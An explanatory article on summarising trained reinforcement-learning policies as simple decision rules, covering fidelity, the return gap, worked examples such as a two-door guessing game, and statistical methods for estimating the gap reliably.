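# Summarising a trained reinforcement-learning policy as a simple decision rule, and the return lost

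## What it means to replace a learned policy with a simple rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that score higher. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, control robots and run simulated electricity grids. The result is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that together turn a description of the situation into an action. The network may act very well, but a person can learn almost nothing about what it will do by reading its weights.

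One way to summarise a trained policy network is to write a short rule that chooses roughly the same actions, run it in place of the network, and measure how much the score drops. This drop, called the return gap, roughly measures how much of the network's skill the rule fails to capture.

### States, actions and returns

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through the example of a factory with one machine. The machine is either good or worn, and in each period the manager either keeps it or replaces it. The machine's condition is the state, the manager's choice is the action, and the money is the reward. Keeping a good machine earns 1, but half the time it is worn by the next period. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing the machine costs 0.5 in either state and guarantees a good one in the next period.

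Here the manager sees the whole state. An agent often sees only part of it, such as a camera image. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginners' tutorial, calls this part an observation.

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

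In the machine example γ is 0.9, so a reward one period away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives another interpretation of γ, in which the run has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step.

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Keep a good machine, replace a worn one" is a deterministic policy, because the same state always leads to the same action. "Replace a worn machine four times in five" is stochastic. This problem is small enough to solve by hand, and the first policy has the highest expected return.

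Nobody can do that for a power grid. Instead, researchers use a neural network as the policy, start it with arbitrary weights, and run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the weights so that actions with good consequences become more probable. People write the reward and the algorithm, and the adjustments produce the policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained such a network to reconnect lines in a simulated grid of 14 substations, with 219 actions available at every step. Their network is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units, but the connections between those layers alone have 65,536 weights.

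Three quantities describe how good a state or an action is under a given policy. The value of a state is the return to expect from there on. The value of an action, written *Q*, is the return to expect after taking that action once and then going back to the policy. The advantage is the difference between them. With E for the average over many runs:

*V*(*s*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, follow the policy]

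*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, take *a*, then follow the policy]

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Rawat explains this using chess. *V* is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits, *Q* is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's habit. The advantage is always zero when averaged over the actions a policy takes in a state, because *V* is the average of *Q* over those same actions.

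Under the best policy, a good machine has a value of 5.34 and a worn one 4.31. Keeping a worn machine for one extra period has an advantage of −0.23, and replacing a good one has an advantage of −1.03. The second mistake loses more than four times as much return as the first, but each adds one to a count of wrong actions.

### A flowchart in place of a network

Suppose the factory trains a network on a fuller description of its situation, including the order book, the machine's temperature and its vibration. An engineer watches the network for a few thousand periods and writes down what it seems to do:

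- Is the machine worn? If not, keep it.
- If it is worn, is a large order due this week? If so, keep it with probability 0.7 and replace it with probability 0.3.
- If it is worn and no large order is due, replace it with probability 0.95 and keep it with probability 0.05.

The simple rule is a probabilistic flowchart made of a few yes-or-no questions, where each path ends in either an action or a set of probabilities over actions. To run it, a computer answers the questions, then takes the given action or picks one at random using those probabilities.

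The probabilities can come from two sources. The network may itself be stochastic, in which case 0.7 describes its own randomness. Or it may be deterministic and respond to something the flowchart leaves out. For example, it might keep the worn machine whenever vibration is low, which is 70 per cent of the time. The flowchart then keeps the machine as often as the network does, but not always on the days when vibration is low. If the timing matters, the factory loses money, and the loss shows up in the return gap.

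A readable rule can also be a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and ends each path in a single action, or a set of formulas. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a complete policy for a toy problem, a car on a hill. The policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one for each action, and selects the action with the largest sum. It takes only a few lines of code but may not be easy to understand, since the user studies they cite found decision trees easier to follow than formulas.

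### Where the practice comes from

The idea of copying a large model into a small one predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) credits it to Bucila and colleagues, who in 2006 trained one compact model on the outputs of a large collection of models. Ba and Caruana used the same method in 2014 to transfer what a deep network had learned to a shallow one, and Hinton and colleagues named the technique distillation.

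Rusu and colleagues applied distillation to policies. They recorded the play of teacher networks trained on Atari video games, along with the value each teacher assigned to every action, then trained smaller student networks to reproduce the relative values. Across ten games, students with a fifteenth of the parameters scored about as well as their teachers, and the smallest, with 4 per cent of the parameters, averaged 84 per cent of the teachers' scores. The students needed less computation to run but were no easier to read. The result suggests that a trained policy can be much simpler than the network needed to learn it, and a readable summary is possible only if something like that is true.

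Two groups replaced the student network with something a person could inspect. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that imitate a network driving a simulated racing car. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fitted decision trees to networks that played simple games, using an algorithm called VIPER. Both methods are forms of imitation learning, which fits one policy to reproduce another's actions. Trees have remained the most common form of substitute. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 34 works that fit a readable substitute to a trained policy, and 17 of them use trees.

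People summarise policies for several reasons, and the reason affects how much a return gap matters. The most basic reason is to check a policy against intuition. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues obtained uses only two of its 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed, so a driver can judge whether it makes sense. The programs performed worse than the networks, but they drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks.

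A summary can also reveal an unexpected failure. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball in play. They found a starting position from which it did lose, which ordinary test games could easily have missed, and fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

A learned policy can also be replaced with a simpler rule so that its behaviour can be formally verified. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the networks that steer a team of drones, because existing software can calculate the probability of a collision between drones controlled by trees but not by the networks. They calculated a collision probability of 0.3 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent. Even at the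 shallower of two depths, each tree has about 1,800 decision points, too many to take in at a glance. Results for the trees apply to the networks only as far as the two behave alike, so they also ran the original networks in simulation; the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, an operator may want to use the rule itself, because it needs less computation or is easier to audit. Dmitruka and Freivalds had both aims for their grid controller. It is hard to tell from their timings how much computation the tree saves, because the simulator must account for most of the measured time. Each simulated step took about 3.1 milliseconds with the network, 3.0 with the tree and 3.8 with a controller that never acts.

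### Acting alike and earning as much

Anyone judging a summary can ask whether it acts like the network and whether it earns as much. Fidelity answers the first question. In its simplest form it is the share of states in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = (states where rule and network agree) ÷ (states checked)

Farooq and Iqbal found that the rule agreed with the policy in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 recorded cases held out of the fitting. A fidelity figure is meaningful only alongside the set of states used to measure it, since a rule can agree with the policy almost always in calm conditions but rarely in an emergency. For stochastic policies, researchers compare the action probabilities as well as the chosen actions.

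The second question calls for running both policies and comparing what they collect:

return gap = average return of the network − average return of the rule

A positive gap means that the rule does worse. A negative gap means that it does better. The units are those of the task, so a gap of 50 might be trivial in one game and ruinous in another. Dividing by what the network gains over random play puts different tasks on one scale:

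normalised gap = return gap ÷ (average return of the network − average return of random play)

The normalised gap is 0 when the rule earns as much as the network and 1 when it does no better than choosing actions at random. Kohler and colleagues report returns on a scale from the random agent to the expert network, and the normalised gap is one minus a score on that scale. A plain percentage of the network's score is different because it includes points that random play would have won anyway.

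The machine example illustrates how the measures work. Suppose a network has learned the best policy, under which the machine is good in two thirds of periods. The table gives three candidate rules, with the machine starting good in each case. Random play, which chooses the action by coin toss every period, earns 1.34, and the network earns 5.34.

| Rule | Fidelity on the network's states | Return | Return gap | Normalised gap |
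|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if good, toss a coin if worn | 83% | 4.83 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Always keep | 67% | 3.45 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| Always replace | 33% | −5.00 | 10.34 | 2.58 |

"Always keep" matches the network's choice two-thirds of the time but loses nearly half of the network's advantage over a random policy. "Always replace" does far worse than random, so its normalised gap exceeds 1.

In this example, higher fidelity goes with a smaller gap, but that need not happen. Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which the policy with fewer disagreements earns less. A real case comes from power-grid control. Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted a tree that chose the network's top action in only 78.3 per cent of stressed states, those where at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit. Yet over 100 fresh episodes of up to three simulated weeks, the tree averaged a return of 5,584.0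 and the network 4,529.9, a return gap of −1,054.1. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, agreed with the network in only 63.3 per cent of states and earned 5,580.6, practically the same as the single tree.

The tree may have outperformed the network it copied for two reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that training had not fully settled, so the network still spread its probability over several actions and sometimes picked a poor one, whereas the tree always takes its preferred action. They also fitted the tree only to stressed states, where decisions matter most. If the first explanation is right, some of the gain came from removing the network's randomness, and the network might have achieved part of the same gain by always taking its most probable action.

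The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on which equipment was connected where. An engineer who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would therefore be misled, even though the tree runs the grid better.

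## Writing a probabilistic flowchart from a policy's behaviour

Dmitruka and Freivalds used an algorithm to fit their tree. A person can also write a rule by hand, which for a small task takes little more than a record of the network's actions and some counting. The method is easiest to follow in a game simple enough to solve with arithmetic.

### The two-door game

A guard starts at door A or door B with equal chance. In each round the agent picks a door, scores 1 if the guard is at the other one, and then sees where the guard was. Before the next round the guard stays put with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to the other door. An episode has 20 rounds, with no discounting.

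Suppose someone trains a network on this game and it ends up playing as follows. In round 1 it has seen nothing, so its choice is a coin toss. From round 2 on, it picks the door opposite the last sighting 95 per cent of the time, and the door where it last saw the guard the other 5 per cent. Picking the opposite door scores if the guard has stayed, and picking the same door scores if the guard has moved, so each of these 19 rounds is worth

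0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

and the average return is 0.5 + 19 × 0.77 = 15.13. The person writing the summary knows none of this and can only watch the network play.

### From a guess to a table of counts

The first step is to write down a guess at what the network does, before looking at the data. For example, the guess might be that it avoids the door where it last saw the guard, or that it stays with a door that has just given a reward. People who watch an agent for a few episodes easily see purposes in its behaviour, and a written guess is harder to adjust afterwards. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) turns each guess into a situation and an action, then counts how often the agent reaches the situation and how often it then takes the action. The researchers tried this on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make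 and deliver onion soup. They guessed that an agent holding soup at the serving counter would hand it over. In one kitchen, a trained agent never handed it over, although it often did the other things they had guessed.

The author next runs the network for many episodes and saves every state and action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping the raw records, because the author will probably want different features later. For the two-door game, 500 episodes give 10,000 choices, and the network has already seen the guard in 9,500 of them.

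The author then picks a few features that a reader will understand. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten features give 1,024, so 10,000 choices would average fewer than ten per combination. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) also uses Overcooked and describes each moment with up to ten features, such as what the agent is holding and which way the nearest pot lies. Each feature has between four and eight possible values, which makes 37,324,800 combinations. In each kitchen, 1,500 recorded episodes covered at most 8,566 of them. For an unrecorded combination, the rule used the probabilities of a recorded one that differed in a single feature, or acted at random if there was none.

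For the two doors, three features will do. The author leaves out round 1 and counts how often the network chose door A under each answer. In a long record the frequencies come to:

| Question | Chose A if yes | Chose A if no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent last see the guard at A? | 5% | 95% | 90 points |
| Did the agent choose A in the previous round? | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Is the round number odd? | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

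The author keeps the question that changes the frequencies most, then counts again for each combination of its answers with the remaining features. After a sighting at B, the network chooses A 95 per cent of the time whether or not it chose A in the previous round. After a sighting at A, the figure is 5 per cent either way. The previous choice adds nothing to the last sighting, so the author drops it. (Algorithms can automate this search, which becomes tedious with more than a handful of features.) The flowchart is then:

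- Is this round 1? If so, toss a coin.
- If not, did the agent last see the guard at A? If so, choose B with probability 0.95 and A with probability 0.05.
- If the agent last saw the guard at B, choose A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05.

The probabilities at each leaf, the end of a path, come straight from the counts. Suppose the network reached a leaf *n* times and chose A on *k* of those visits. A rule that chooses A with probability *p* would produce exactly those choices with probability

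*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives *k*/*p* = (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), so *p* = *k*/*n*. The observed frequency makes the record most probable, so it is the maximum-likelihood fit. The same holds with more than two actions. If the network chose A on 4,512 of 4,750 visits, the leaf assigns A a probability of 0.95. This number is less reliable for a leaf with few visits, because of sampling error.

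### Running the rule

The last step is to play the game using the flowchart. The table compares it with three other rules for rounds 2 to 20, all of which choose by coin toss in round 1. Fidelity is the probability that a rule and the network choose the same door in a situation from the network's own games, when their random numbers are drawn independently.

| Rule from round 2 on | Fidelity | Average return | Return gap | Normalised gap |
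|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 10.00 | 5.13 | 1.00 |
| Repeat own previous choice 73% of the time | 60% | 10.00 | 5.13 | 1.00 |
| Choose opposite the last sighting 95% of the time | 88% | 15.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always choose opposite the last sighting | 93% | 15.70 | −0.57 | −0.11 |

An author who counted only how often the network chose each door would write the fair coin. Although it reproduces those overall frequencies perfectly, it captures none of the network's skill.

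The second rule copies a real regularity in the record and still earns no more than the coin. The network's previous choice is a clue to where the guard was, because the network was responding to the guard when it made that choice. When the rule is playing, its previous choice goes back to a coin toss and carries no information about the guard. A feature can therefore predict the network's actions well and be useless for acting. (Adding a question about whether the previous choice scored would fix this, since the choice and the score together reveal where the guard was.)

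The flowchart matches the network's return, but the simpler rule of always choosing opposite the last sighting earns more. The network departs from this rule 0.95 times per episode on average, and each departure reduces its chance of scoring from 0.8 to 0.2. This lowers its average return by 0.57 points per episode, which accounts for the whole difference between the network and the simpler rule. The simpler rule also has higher fidelity than the flowchart, because the flowchart departs from it 5 per cent of the time but at different moments from the network. By likelihood, however, the simpler rule is the worst of the four, since it gives zero probability to any record in which the network departs from it even once. An author should therefore keep the 95 per cent probability when describing the network, but round it up to 100 per cent when writing a rule for use.

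### When to round

Rounding is safe in this game because the 5 per cent is noise. The fair coin's 50 per cent, however, arose because the rule left out the variable that made the network's choices highly predictable. The frequencies at a leaf are not enough to tell noise from a missing variable.

A second network could detect the guard's footsteps in a quarter of the rounds when the guard moves, and go back to the door of the last sighting only in those rounds, which are 5 per cent of the total. The frequencies after each sighting would be the same as before, and so would the flowchart. The previous choice would predict the next one better, at about 80 and 20 per cent instead of 73 and 27, but it would still not improve on predictions from the last sighting, so the author would drop it again. But this network scores in the 80 per cent of rounds when the guard stays and the 5 per cent when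 it detects the guard moving, for an average return of 0.5 + 19 × 0.85 = 16.65. Copying its 95 per cent leaves a gap of 1.52, and rounding up to 100 per cent leaves a gap of 0.95. To close the remaining gap, the author has to add the footsteps to the flowchart.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues tested two versions of each rule in Overcooked, one that copied the recorded action frequencies and one that always took the most frequent action. At one leaf, where the agent is holding soup at the serving counter, the copying version hands it over with probability 0.94 and the rounded version always does. In two of the five kitchens, the rounded rules consistently outscored the trained networks, while the copying rules did not. In a third, where the cooks have to avoid blocking each other in narrow corridors, the rounded rules failed, but the copying rules scored almost as well as the networks. In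 a fourth, where the cooks have to pass ingredients to each other, the rules did well only when they included the partner's position. Rounding is worth trying, but an author has to score the rounded rules to find out whether it removed noise or something the policy needed.

### Boolean rules for a lava gridworld

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) summarises a network that crosses a five-by-five grid to reach a goal. The agent loses 1 point and the episode ends if it steps into lava. It earns up to 1.9 points for reaching the goal, depending on how direct its route was. The network sees the whole grid as an image. For the summary, the researchers chose a much smaller set of features, which record whether each square in a three-by-two block in front of the agent is lava, wall, goal or empty. They recorded 1,500 test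 episodes, 500 from each of three training runs. The networks averaged 1.83 points per episode and reached the goal 97 per cent of the time.

An algorithm then searched for short rules that join conditions with "and" and "or", first to separate turning from moving forward and then to separate right from left. For turning, it found the rule "turn if lava or a wall is ahead". The network's action matched this rule 99 per cent of the time when lava was ahead, but only 58 per cent of the time when a wall was ahead.

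Overall, the rules correctly predicted whether the network would turn in 80 per cent of steps, and which way in 84 per cent. McCarthy and colleagues also give an F1 score of 62 per cent for turning, a measure that ignores steps where the rules and the network both go forward. Together, the 80 and 62 per cent figures imply that turns made up between 16 and 36 per cent of all steps. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weaker than it looks, since a rule that always went forward would have matched the network in 64 to 84 per cent of steps, even though it would eventually walk the agent into a wall or the lava. Some of the errors probably come from the rules' narrow view, since the network can also detect a goal on the far side of the grid.

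The 58 per cent is harder to interpret. The networks sometimes walked into walls, which achieves nothing, and in some of the failed episodes the agent got stuck in one place until time ran out. If the network always takes its top-rated action, an agent that walks into a wall sees the same image again and repeats the mistake. A few stuck episodes could then supply a large share of the 42 per cent, which would reflect a rare fault rather than a general habit. A flowchart that copied the 0.58 would waste about 0.7 of a step on average at every wall in every episode. One that always turned would never get stuck this way, but it would not show readers that the network does.

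McCarthy and colleagues propose using such rules as guardrails, for example by forbidding the network to move forward when lava is ahead. They did not run the rules in place of the network, so they measured the summary's fidelity but not the return lost by using it.

### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is a more detailed attempt to predict a network's choices. Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the networks sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues took one of these networks, with 3.5 million parameters, and looked for features of the maze that predicted which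 it would do.

The team wrote down predictions, then watched videos of the network and turned their impressions into measurable features. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to any square. If the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate, they do so at a single fork, which the team called the decision square. The 11 candidate features came from measuring distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner, both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The team ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded those with no fork and those with the cheese in its usual region, which left 5,239 runs.

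The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" is right 71.4 per cent of the time. The team then used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the runs and tested them on the rest. The best single feature, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region, was right 77.5 per cent of the time. Three distances together reached 82.4 per cent:

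- from the cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The network was less likely to reach the cheese as each of the three distances grew. Taking these distances into account removes about two fifths of the errors made by the "always cheese" rule. Some of the remaining errors must come from unmeasured features, and some from the network's own randomness, which no features could predict.

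The weights are less certain than the accuracy because the distances are strongly correlated with each other. The team's first online write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, used four features and found that the network was more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was *farther* from the corner, the opposite of what the team expected. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, of the team, later concluded that this effect was a statistical artefact. They also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed. The network reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese, which is much better evidence than a regression weight. The straight-line distance from fork to cheese had less support. Dropping it reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first batch of runs and made no difference in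 a second batch of 10,000.

Sorting runs by whether they reached the cheese also hid the fact that in some mazes the network went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team admitted in the first write-up that they had expected two goals and so dismissed these cases as exceptions.

Mini and colleagues did not run their predictor as a policy. It predicts where an episode will end, so running it would require adding rules for how to get there. The return gap could also be a poor guide to how well a rule describes this network. Only the cheese earns a reward, so a rule that always walked to the cheese would earn more than the network in these mazes and have a negative gap, yet it would leave out the attraction to the corner that made the network worth studying.

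The team used the statistics to decide what to look for inside the network. About halfway through it, they found 11 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, that track the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of them often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the task with a simpler maze generator to study how to prevent this kind of failure.

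Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to 108 new agents, each trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and counted which object it reached first. They then gave each object a single score per agent, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other:

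P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

For each agent, 24 scores replace 276 sets of frequencies. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7 per cent of the pairs held out of the fitting. This measures only whether the scores predict which object the agent chose more often, so a prediction of 55 per cent counts as correct even if the agent chose that object 95 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts the agents' choices from their training history alone.

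## Measuring the return gap

The average returns for the two-door game can be calculated exactly because the example specifies how the guard and the network behave. For a real network, a researcher has to estimate the averages for the network and the rule by running each for many episodes, and chance affects the estimates. In the two-door game, the rounded rule (always choose the door opposite the last sighting) earns 0.57 points more per episode than the network on average. But if each were run for only 20 episodes, the network would still have the higher average about one time in six.

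### How many episodes

Suppose the researcher runs each policy for *n* episodes and takes the difference between the two mean returns. The standard error measures how far this difference typically strays from the true gap. It depends on how much returns vary between episodes, given by the standard deviations *s*₁ for the network and *s*₂ for the rule:

standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n* + *s*₂²/*n*)

The estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95 per cent confidence interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of these intervals would contain the true gap. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large sample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a multiplier of 2.26 for the mean of ten results and 4.30 for the mean of three.

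In the two-door game, whether a policy scores in one round tells us nothing about whether it will score in another, so the variances (squared standard deviations) of the 20 rounds simply add up. A round that scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

network: 0.25 + 19 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 3.615

rounded rule: 0.25 + 19 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.290

To estimate the gap to within ±0.2, each policy needs

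*n* = 1.96² × (3.615 + 3.290) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 664 episodes

With 50 episodes each, the interval would be ±0.73, which is wider than the gap. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many episodes.

This formula relies on the sample to show how variable the returns are. Hoeffding's inequality is a cruder alternative that needs only independent episodes and a known lowest return *a* and highest return *b*. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, use it to evaluate networks that imitate a slower planning program. A policy's sample mean will be within ε of its true mean, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

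*n* ≥ (*b* − *a*)²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

Returns in the two-door game lie between 0 and 20. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 18,400 episodes for one policy's mean alone, and bounding the gap takes about 36,900 of each policy. The numbers are so large because the inequality has to cover even a policy that scores 0 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half. The standard deviation would then be 10, when the network's is 1.9. Chakraborty and colleagues say that far fewer episodes usually suffice. In one layout of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, they knew the best policy's true success rate to be 0.827, and under 100 simulated games gave a good estimate of it. (By the ordinary formula, 100 games give about ±0.07.)

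The ordinary formula for the interval can fail badly when disasters are rare. A rule that crashes in one episode out of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a crash. The sample mean would then be too high and the variation too low, so the interval would be too narrow and centred too high. Patterson and colleagues had this problem when they trained networks on a small navigation task and about 5 per cent of the networks scored terribly. A sample of ten networks has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the bad ones, and they needed about 30 to estimate the average accurately.

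### Giving both policies the same luck

Much of the variation in return in the two-door game comes from the guard's moves and is unrelated to which policy is better. A researcher can remove this variation by running the network and the rule against the same guard moves, subtracting one return from the other, and averaging the differences over many pairs of runs.

If both policies also use the same coin toss in round 1, they score identically except when the network departs from the rule. In each later round the network does 1 point worse with probability 0.04, 1 point better with probability 0.01, and otherwise the same. The difference has a variance of 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491 per round, or 0.933 over 19 rounds, so

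*n* = 1.96² × 0.933 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90 pairs

| What the two runs share | Variance of the difference | Episodes per policy for ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.90 | 664 |
| The guard's start and moves | 1.43 | 138 |
| The guard's start and moves, and the first coin toss | 0.93 | 90 |

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general formula:

variance of paired estimate = variance of independent estimate − (2/*n*) × covariance of the two returns

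When the two returns have similar variance and correlation ρ, pairing improves precision as much as multiplying the number of episodes by 1/(1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.87, which gives a factor of about 7.4. Sharma tested the method on a simulated economy, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. From the same 44 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the change in wealth inequality (the Gini coefficient) was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. The fall in inequality was therefore statistically detectable only with pairing.

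Pairing increases the variance of the difference when luck that helps one policy hurts the other. Suppose the researcher compares the rounded rule with one that always goes back to the door of the last sighting. In every round after the first, exactly one of the two scores, so pairing raises the variance from 6.6 to 12.2.

Sharing the guard's moves also leaves the policies' own randomness in place. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a study of training language-model agents, splits the variance of returns into a part due to the environment and a remainder, and calls the environment's fraction the luck share. For the two-door network, the luck share is 68 per cent. When the luck share is high, repeated runs of one policy against the same guard moves add little information about its average return. By Sakib's formula, ten runs of the network against a single sequence of guard moves estimate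 that average only as precisely as 1.4 independent runs would. Every new pair should therefore get new guard moves.

Giving two runs the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's stream of random numbers, may not be enough to pair them. The network uses a random number in every round, while the rounded rule uses one only in round 1. If the guard draws from the same stream, its moves in the two runs will be decided by different random numbers by round 3. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate streams for agent and environment, which fixes the problem here. In a more complicated task, the two policies may trigger different events, so that even with a separate environment stream, the same event gets different random numbers in the two runs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) proposes tying each random number to the event it decides, such as "the guard's move before round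 7", so that an extra event in one run doesn't change the numbers used for other events.

### Choices that change the figure

A precise estimate of the gap can still mislead readers who do not know what the researcher compared. A stochastic network can either sample each action from its own probabilities or be greedy and always take the most probable one. The greedy version of the two-door network is identical to the rounded rule, so measuring against it gives a gap of zero instead of −0.57.

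The difference can be much larger. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained networks with both sampled and greedy actions on eight video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels at random. In Miner, on levels the networks had not trained on, they averaged 5.93 when sampling and 0.60 when greedy, against 1.17 for random play. A rule that earned 3 points would therefore have a gap of 2.93 measured against the sampling policy and −2.40 against the greedy one. In Fruitbot the greedy networks did better, 25.79 to 22.89, so no standard correction converts one figure into the other. Keshari suggests that a greedy policy may repeat a failing sequence of moves that a more random policy would eventually escape, but did not isolate the cause. These networks had little training and still spread their probabilities widely. The choice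 should matter less for a network that nearly always gives one action a much higher probability than the rest.

Researchers often leave this choice to the software. Keshari checked 11 published codebases that test agents on new ProcGen levels, and nine had no explicit setting for it in the evaluation code. If the aim is to explain a network in use, the natural comparison is with the network as its operator runs it. Otherwise, it is safest to report both.

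Normalising the gap requires measuring a third policy, the baseline. In the ProcGen game Heist, the sampled networks averaged 2.88 on new levels and random play averaged 3.15. Dividing a gap by the network's gain over random play would be meaningless here, because that gain is −0.27 and indistinguishable from zero. Even a sound baseline's return is only an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) averages 2,000 episodes for each of its two reference policies, random and optimal, and warns that noise can still push a nearly optimal policy above the optimal score. A normalised gap slightly below zero may likewise be only noise.

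Random play can also be too easy to beat. Keshari mentions two stricter baselines: the best single action repeated forever, and a policy trained without seeing the game. In the factory example, the best single action is to always keep the machine. Using that baseline raises the normalised gap of the rule "keep if good, toss a coin if worn" from 0.13 to 0.275. Publishing the raw returns of the network, the rule and the baseline lets readers recalculate the gap as they like.

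Researchers must also choose which average to report. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. They designed it for comparing algorithms over many games with only a few training runs each, where one extreme score can dominate an ordinary mean. Kohler and colleagues use it to compare methods of fitting rules. It is a poor choice for the episodes of a single rule, because it can discard rare failures. Suppose a network always earns 100, and a rule earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The gap is 10 by the mean, 0 by the interquartile mean and 100 in the worst case. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection about training runs. Some of their agents in a moon-landing game flew off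 into space, and dropping them as outliers would have hidden a real fault in the algorithm. The worst case also has a drawback, because the lowest return seen can fall but never rise as the researcher runs more episodes. The share of episodes below a stated failing score is easier to compare between studies.

Running more episodes makes the estimated gap more precise for one network and one rule, but it does not show how the gap would change if someone retrained the network from different random starting weights and fitted a new rule to it. For a claim about a method of extracting rules, the sample size is therefore the number of separately trained networks, however many episodes each one plays. Suppose five networks have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.7, each measured almost exactly. The mean is 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.84. The interval is not very informative with so few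 networks and one so unlike the others, so the researcher should report all five gaps. One network is enough if the purpose is to explain that network.

Choosing the best of many rules makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose an author writes 20 rules for the two-door game, all with a true average of 15.70, and tests each for 100 episodes. Each sample mean has a standard error of 0.18, so the highest of the 20 will on average be about 0.34 too high. The top-scoring rule would then seem to beat the network by 0.91 instead of 0.57. Running that rule again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new result corrects this. Kohler and colleagues did so after fitting about 40,000 rules, running the best rule of each type on each task for 100 new episodes.

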